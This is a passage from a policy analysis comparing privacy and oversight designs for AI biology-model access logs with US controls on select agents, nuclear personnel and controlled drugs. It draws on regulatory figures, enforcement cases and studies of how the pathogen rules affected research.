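| Automated review only | No person reads the queries | Nobody can tell a vaccine study from an attack when software confuses them |
| Metadata only | The developer keeps no content | Reviewers know that something was flagged but not what |
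| Customer-held logs and keys | The developer's staff can't read the log | A dishonest institution can ignore an alert |
| Keys split with a third party | No single organisation can read the log | Urgent cases take longer |
| Grouped summaries | Individual laboratories are hidden | Rare misuse is hidden too |
| Confidential computing | The developer can't see queries even while the model processes them | The developer can't search old conversations |

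In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports that Anthropic began introducing customer-held logs for both Mythos and Fable in November 2026. If Anthropic's software finds a problem in the stored data, the customer gets the details and Anthropic gets only an alert. The alert is an important safeguard because Anthropic can at least question a customer that keeps triggering it without explaining why.

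The arrangement suits a bank better than a small laboratory. The customer has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). If twenty scientists each sent 50 queries a day and software wrongly flagged 5% of them, someone would have to spend about four hours a day reading 50 false alerts at five minutes each. Anthropic's system looks for patterns across many queries and may raise far fewer alerts, but a laboratory still needs a reviewer who understands both the science and the alerts and who isn't the person under suspicion. The June retention rule also remained in place for customers without an enterprise contract, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*, so laboratories that can't afford one may get less privacy.

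A third party could help where neither the developer nor the institution fully trusts the other. The log would be encrypted, and its key split between the developer, the university and an independent biosecurity body, so that any two could open it together. A standard way to do this is to hide the key, *s*, in a straight line:

*y* = *s* + *r* × *x*

Software draws a line with a random slope *r* that crosses the vertical axis at *s*, and gives each party one point on it. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and therefore *s*, but a single point gives no information about *s* because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock.) A curious employee of the developer couldn't read the log alone, and a dishonest university couldn't stop the other two parties from opening it. Someone would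 have to pay for the biosecurity body to answer calls at night.

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarises conversations in bulk. A model extracts the topic of each conversation, software groups similar ones, and another model describes each group without private details. Clio drops groups with too few users. It works well for learning that many biologists get blocked when they ask about cell culture, so it could help a developer fix its false alarms. It is a poor tool for finding a single insider, because if a group needed at least 50 users to appear, a five-person laboratory asking about live virus would never show up.

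Confidential computing goes furthest in keeping queries private. The model runs in a sealed part of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted, and the chip produces a signed report of which software is running. The customer's computer checks that report before sending a query. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a version it calls private inference. A safety classifier can run inside the sealed area and send out only an alert, so the developer can keep automated detection.

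A classifier can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's did for eleven months with its contractors. Anthropic could search the transcripts afterwards because it still had them, but it could not have done so under private inference with no stored copy. A developer that offers private inference for its most capable biology models should therefore require the customer to keep an encrypted copy of the transcripts for a fixed period, and should test every day that the alerts still arrive.

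## Comparison with controls on dangerous materials

Governments have controlled access to dangerous pathogens, nuclear material and drugs for decades, so they have far more experience with those controls than anyone has with conditions on AI access. The closest comparison is the US system for select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the government regulates. These include the organisms that cause anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, and the toxin ricin.

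The main rules for agents that threaten people are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the federal regulations. The steps below follow the text in force on 18 August 2026, as published in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005). The health and agriculture departments enforce these rules, and similar ones for animal and plant diseases, through the Federal Select Agent Program. The program's latest annual report covers 2024.

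The rules apply only to what is on the list. The university influenza group from the earlier examples could work on live seasonal flu without registering, but would have to register to work on the reconstructed 1918 virus. Chikungunya, the subject of the first case in Anthropic's misuse report, is not on the list.

### Registering a laboratory

A laboratory needs a certificate of registration before it can hold a select agent. In its application, the laboratory lists the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Inspectors visit before the government issues a certificate. The certificate covers particular agents and activities at one location and lasts at most three years.

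At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held certificates, and 36% of them were academic. Getting a certificate can take years. One of the seven new registrations that regulators approved in 2024 had been pending since 2019.

A registered laboratory must get approval before it changes its work, whereas OpenAI, in its biology addendum, only asks customers to report material changes. In 2024 regulators approved 551 changes to existing research objectives and 126 new objectives, or about three per organisation. These figures suggest that busy laboratories can manage a few updates a year, at least when their registration depends on it, though they might still forget to update a narrow description of their work for an AI developer. The figures don't show how many changes went unreported.

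Each organisation must also appoint a responsible official with the authority to make it comply. The official must pass a government security check, be physically present at the site and make sure someone inspects every registered room each year. If the official leaves, the organisation must tell the government immediately and can keep using its select agents only if it appoints another approved person. OpenAI also requires customers to name a lead for insider threats, but they choose that person without any outside check.

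### Checking each person

Nobody may have access to a select agent without personal approval. The rules define access broadly enough to include a technician who could get the key to the freezer but never opens it.

To get approval, each person submits information for a security risk assessment by the FBI. The FBI checks electronic records for anything that legally bars the person, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use or being in the country illegally. The government may also refuse someone whom a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of having links to terrorism or being an agent of a foreign power. Approval lasts at most three years, after which the person needs a new assessment.

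By the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year, the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and the FBI identified 18 people as barred:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| In the country illegally | 7 |
| Criminal conviction | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Court or official finding about mental health | 1 |
| Under indictment | 1 |

None of these reasons is evidence that someone wants to make a weapon. The check is good at excluding people whose past has left an official record, and it probably discourages some others from applying. It would do little to stop a respected scientist with a clean record, as Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, appeared to be for most of his career.

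The rules are stricter for Tier 1 agents, which the government thinks carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. About half of registered organisations (119 of 230) are approved for them. An organisation must assess whether someone is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and must keep assessing them afterwards. Staff must report any incident or condition, whether their own or a colleague's, that could make someone unsafe to work with the agent. They also attend a yearly briefing on insider threats. Only people with specific permission may enter the laboratories outside normal hours. For smallpox, anyone with unescorted access needs a Top Secret clearance.

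Most of this depends on colleagues reporting concerns, and they rarely use the official hotlines. Since 2015, the two government departments have received at most five confidential reports a year about select agents. Colleagues may raise many more concerns within their own institutions, but nobody publishes a count of those.

### Records, inspections and missing vials

A registered laboratory keeps an inventory of every select agent in long-term storage. When someone takes a vial out, the record must show who moved it, what they used it for and when it went back. The laboratory also records the name of each person who enters the area, with the date and time. It must keep these records for three years, control who can open them and be able to verify that they are authentic.

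Registered organisations must do a full count when they move a collection, when a principal investigator arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. Government inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one per registered organisation. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue its final inspection reports and met its 30-day target for 88% of them.

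If a select agent goes missing, the laboratory must notify the regulators and the police immediately and send a full report within seven days. It must do so even if it has already found the agent. It must also immediately report any release that exposes a worker or escapes the containment equipment.

In 2024 laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses of select agents. One laboratory recovered its material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as using up a vial without updating the inventory. These reports resemble the false alarms from query logs, but nine a year are few enough for the FBI to look at each one. Laboratories also reported 273 releases, of which 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that can discover a select agent while testing a patient's sample. None of the releases made anyone ill.

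These numbers depend on honest reporting. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university did not report it until the following year, after a watchdog group asked for its records. Regulators then suspended the university's select agent research, and it paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

### Losing approval

The government can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration if the laboratory breaks the rules, if someone in charge is legally barred, or if this is necessary to protect public health. The laboratory must then stop all work with the agents at once, secure them and follow instructions for disposing of them.

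An organisation has 30 days to appeal in writing, and an individual who loses access has 180 days. A revoked registration stays revoked during the appeal. The health department reviews its own decisions, so the appeal is not fully independent. Four of the people barred in 2024 appealed, and none succeeded.

Regulators rarely suspend or revoke a registration, and they did neither in 2024. They referred one organisation for investigation that year over its inventory and records. A laboratory with widespread problems can agree to a corrective action plan, under which regulators help it fix them by set dates. Two laboratories had such plans during the year. These plans are similar to the remediation that OpenAI can demand from a GPT-Rosalind customer.

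The penalties are serious when regulators use them. By statute, civil fines can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Some experiments, such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug that doctors rely on, need special permission. Two violations of that rule led to fines of between $40,000 and $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *restricted experiments*. Possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten for someone legally barred from access.

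### Nuclear workers: checking people continuously

The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people whose jobs give them access to nuclear weapons or large quantities of weapons-usable material. It is meant to detect when a trusted person starts to change, whereas an FBI records check shows whether someone has already been in serious trouble.

Each worker needs a high-level security clearance and must be recertified every year. Recertification involves a supervisor's review, a medical assessment with a psychological evaluation, and another review of the worker's security file. Workers also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues.

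If a supervisor has reason to doubt a worker's reliability, the supervisor must immediately remove the worker from sensitive duties. The removal is a precaution, and under the regulations it is not in itself a reason to cut the worker's pay or benefits. The worker can later ask for a hearing. These protections make it easier for a supervisor to act on a weak suspicion, because a mistaken removal does the worker less harm. An AI developer could likewise tell an institution that suspending a scientist's access is not a finding of misconduct, and the institution could promise not to treat it as one.

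Annual psychological interviews would be a poor fit for most scientists who want elevated access to a model. They are expensive, intrusive and fallible. If such a programme wrongly judged 2% of the 8,902 people approved for select agents to be unreliable, it would remove about 178 reliable scientists from their work. The nuclear programme accepts these drawbacks because very few people have access to a nuclear weapon and one bad decision could be catastrophic, whereas most questions to a biology model are far less dangerous.

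### Controlled drugs: making the quantities balance

A laboratory that uses drugs such as ketamine or morphine must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Researchers normally renew their registration every year. They count their stock at least every two years and keep their records for two years. They must report a theft or significant loss in writing within one business day.

The DEA's main tool is reconciliation, which means checking that quantities add up:

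expected stock = opening stock + received − used − destroyed − transferred

Suppose a laboratory starts the year with 1,000 mg of ketamine, receives 2,000 mg, uses 1,750 mg and destroys 50 mg. It should have 1,200 mg left. If it has only 1,150 mg, someone must explain the missing 50 mg.

Reconciliation fails to detect theft when the thief also writes the record. If a technician uses 200 mg in an experiment, records 250 mg and keeps the other 50 mg, the books still balance. To catch this, an auditor needs a second source, such as laboratory notes showing how many animals the technician treated and how much each one weighed. An auditor of AI access has a similar reason to compare the query log with the laboratory notebook.

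The drug system also shows the risk of relying on sellers to police their customers. US drug distributors must look for orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern and report them to the DEA as suspicious. During the opioid epidemic, distributors supplied pharmacies with huge numbers of painkillers, and in 2017 the largest distributor, McKesson, agreed to pay $150 million over claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, since they lose revenue when they cut off a customer. But they have much more to lose from one biological attack than a distributor had from one suspicious order, which may make them more careful.

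### The executive order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. The order requires agencies to add new terms to federal life-science grants and contracts. Under these terms, an organisation that breaks the rules on dangerous research can lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's.

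For a university, a five-year ban on government funding would be far worse than the fines for violating select agent rules. A large medical school can receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the government, so even a small chance of a ban should concern the university's president.

The order also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, so the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, applies. An organisation that falsely certifies compliance may owe three times the government's losses. A colleague who knows about this can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which gives them a financial reason to report it. AI access programmes have nothing similar, though a developer could offer rewards for reporting violations.

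The order did not change the select agent penalties. As of August 2026, the section on fines is much the same as before and leaves them to the health department's inspector general. The order mainly affects research funding, and it gave the White House science office 120 days to produce a stricter policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy of 20 July 2026 seems to be the result, and it came more than ten months after the deadline. The funding penalties have little effect on private companies that take no federal money, and the order asked for a separate plan for those companies.

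### The four systems side by side

In this table, the AI column describes OpenAI's biology addendum and the two developers' usual logging:

| | Select agents | Nuclear reliability | Controlled drugs | AI access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute and regulations | Federal regulations | Statute and regulations | Contract |
| Who vets | FBI and regulators | Energy Department, doctors and supervisors | DEA | Developer vets the institution, which picks the users |
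| What is recorded | Stocks, uses, transfers and room entries | Health, test results and conduct | Quantities received, used and destroyed | Questions, answers, accounts and times |
| Retention | 3 years | Set by federal rules on personnel records | 2 years | Often 30 days, sometimes nothing |
| Independent inspection | Yes, with or without notice | By other Energy Department offices | By DEA investigators | None required |
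| Reporting deadline | Immediately | Immediate removal from duties | One business day | 24 hours |
| Penalty | Fines, lost registration, prison | Removal from sensitive work | Fines, lost registration, prison | Lost access and a possible claim for damages |
| Appeal | In writing to the department | Reconsideration or a hearing | Hearing, then the courts | None in the addendum |

The reporting deadlines are similar, and OpenAI's 24-hour limit is reasonable by comparison. The controls differ most in who checks compliance and what happens to someone caught breaking the rules.

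### A missing vial and a copied answer

A laboratory can count its vials, notice that one is missing and ask who took it. A developer can't detect a copied answer this way, because copying leaves the original in place. If a scientist photographs her screen, the developer's log looks the same as if she hadn't. Regulators can also order a laboratory to destroy its anthrax, but a developer that revokes a scientist's access can't take back the answers she already has.

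Counting living things is less reliable than counting plutonium or ketamine. The rules require laboratories to record toxins by quantity, down to the milligram, but stored pathogens by container. This makes sense because pathogens multiply. Someone can steal a pathogen by taking a tiny sample from a vial and putting the vial back, and every vial will still be there at the next count.

A count can also reveal theft only if the list of stocks is complete. In February 2009 the Army laboratory where Ivins had worked stopped its select agent research because it had problems accounting for its stocks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. A search then found more than 9,000 vials that were not in the laboratory's database. Most were probably left over from old projects, but nobody would have known if one had been stolen.

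Unlike an inventory, a query log records what a person wanted to know. An inventory has a space for the purpose of each use, but the scientist fills it in and can write "vaccine study" whether or not it is true. A scientist who asks a model for help has to describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer, so the questions are harder to disguise than an inventory entry. They can also reveal an interest in a dangerous experiment before anyone handles the material.

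People ask AI models about things they would never do, and a log of their questions doesn't show whether they went into the laboratory afterwards. The strongest evidence would combine that log with the record of who signed out dangerous materials. If a scientist asked how to dry anthrax spores and the next day signed out a vial for a project that needed only liquid samples, the institution would have a very good reason to talk to her.

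Entry records and AI query logs rarely both last long enough to be combined. A laboratory might discover that a vial is missing two years after someone took it, during the count that follows a principal investigator's departure. The entry records would still exist, but a developer that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted the queries. An institution that holds select agents could solve this by keeping its own transcripts for three years, as long as it keeps its freezer records, at least for the few people who have access to both the pathogen and the model. The loss of privacy would then affect only a small group that has already accepted much closer checks.

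Controls on materials also leave out most knowledge. The select agent rules cover viral genetic material only if it can produce an infectious virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls this focus on whole genomes a key limitation, because smaller pieces fall outside the rules. A model can explain how the pieces fit together without anyone handling a regulated substance. Conditions on AI access are therefore useful even in a laboratory that follows the select agent rules, because they cover a stage of the work that those rules do not.

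### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

OpenAI sets the conditions for access, sells that access, decides whether customers have complied and handles any complaints. Select agent laboratories, by contrast, are overseen by an agency that earns nothing from their research and answers to Congress.

The agency isn't fully independent either. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the select agent programme because it sat inside two departments that run regulated laboratories. But those departments publish how many laboratories they inspect, how many people they refuse and how many vials go missing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes comparable figures for its biology access programme.

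OpenAI can change its contract terms in a day, while a federal regulation can take years to change, and AI models change much faster than pathogens do. A contract can also reach a customer in another country, where US inspectors have no authority. But a scientist who loses access under a contract can legally buy access from another company or download an open-weight model. Under the select agent rules, no registered laboratory may give the pathogen to a scientist who has lost access, and keeping it herself is a crime.

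The select agent system also has few people to check. It has fewer than 9,000 approved users, while the United States has hundreds of thousands of biologists, because most research needs no select agents. An AI developer that wanted FBI-style checks on everyone who uses a biology model would need to run far more checks, and would have no right to search the FBI's records. Checking only the users who get answers that the developer blocks for everyone else would be more realistic.

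### What the pathogen rules cost science

Congress tightened the select agent rules through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a 2002 bioterrorism law. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) studied how this affected research by analysing the published literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to each field, and used shared authorship to map which institutions worked together. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent.

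Their most striking result was the fall in papers per million dollars of US research funding:

| Subject | Before | After | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the comparison bacterium, *Klebsiella*, also became more expensive, so the new rules can't explain the whole increase. After dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase, the cost rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. These figures are rough, but the anthrax increase is still large.

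A bigger problem with blaming the rules is that funding also grew sharply. The number of anthrax papers rose after 2002 while papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3, so funding must have grown more than 5.7 times. Any field that suddenly gets that much money will probably become less efficient, because some of it goes to buildings, newcomers who need years to learn the work, and weaker projects that would not have won a grant before. The comparison with *Klebsiella* doesn't correct for this, because that field had no similar attack to bring in money. Dias and colleagues also could not match particular grants to particular papers, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality.

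Accounts from scientists who did the work are more direct evidence that the rules were part of the cause. As Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their research took and that money had gone into cameras, guards and walls. Laboratories had to record the exact volumes they moved from one container to another. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist, said it was becoming "grossly impossible to do meaningful research". Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory, said getting clearance for a high-containment laboratory took about a month when she arrived in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010.

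Some of that delay came from requirements outside the select agent rules. Hensley noted that the Army adds its own, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how other government agencies did the same. With AI access, a university's lawyers could easily add more forms than the developer asked for.

The effects on collaboration were mixed. Networks of institutions working on anthrax and Ebola both grew after 2002. Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but fewer of the anthrax papers that did not require live, dangerous bacteria. Grant's article gives the impression that foreign collaboration fell for both pathogens, but the paper found that it rose for Ebola. Counting joint papers can miss problems, though. Hensley's laboratory had spent nine months trying to get from Germany a virus sample taken from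 an American soldier who had died.

The anthrax result is odd, because research without dangerous bacteria should have been the least affected. Perhaps American scientists avoided foreign partners out of caution, or foreign scientists found other colleagues. If either explanation is right, strict rules can discourage work they don't cover, and AI developers' rules could have the same effect.

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that American scientists did not leave the field in large numbers and that a few powerful institutions did not take control of it, though both had been feared. The Army collaborated more than before. But authors entered and left anthrax and Ebola research faster than *Klebsiella* research, which may mean that scientists tried the field and found the rules too tiresome.

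AI access conditions should be much less burdensome than controls on dangerous materials. They need no guards or walls, and software logs queries automatically, whereas a person has to fill in a freezer record by hand. The problems most likely to carry over are slow approvals and difficulty including foreign colleagues. A six-month wait would be worse for AI access than for a laboratory, because the model might be out of date by the time the scientist got it.

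### Did the rules make anyone safer?

One argument that the rules improved security is that the government now has better records of who holds dangerous agents. According to Gronvall (2008), in *Improving the Select Agent Program*, officials in 2001 did not know how many American laboratories held anthrax or how many people in them could reach it, which made that year's attacks harder to investigate. The earlier 1996 law dealt mainly with transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never sent it anywhere could go unnoticed. The government now has a database of every registered laboratory, its agents and the people with access, which investigators could use as a starting point if someone mailed anthrax again.

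That is an improvement even if the rules deter no one. The later rules also address weaknesses that the Ivins case exposed, such as unsupervised work at night. They probably would not have kept Ivins out, since a trusted anthrax specialist could easily have got permission to work late, but someone would have had to approve it.

It is much harder to show that the rules have prevented an attack. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003 work in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness or death among the general public. This is good news but weak evidence, because such attacks were extremely rare before the rules too. Suppose that, without any rules, an insider would carry out an attack once every 50 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would be:

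*e*^(−22/50) ≈ 64%

Even if attacks happened once every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in roughly two decades would be about 41%. The absence of attacks is therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not the rules work.

Reported thefts have the same weakness, because a laboratory can report only the thefts it notices. *Pathogen Security* cites the scientists Casadevall and Relman, who warned that the rules might even leave the public more vulnerable to an attack, by slowing research on vaccines and treatments. Nobody has measured that effect either, and measuring it would be just as hard.

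Regulators could at least measure how quickly a laboratory notices that something is missing. With the agreement of the responsible official, an inspector could add a few harmless dummy vials to the inventory, have someone remove one without recording it, and time how long the staff take to report the loss. The report of no thefts in 2024 would be much more reassuring if the average laboratory took a day than if it took until the next full count.
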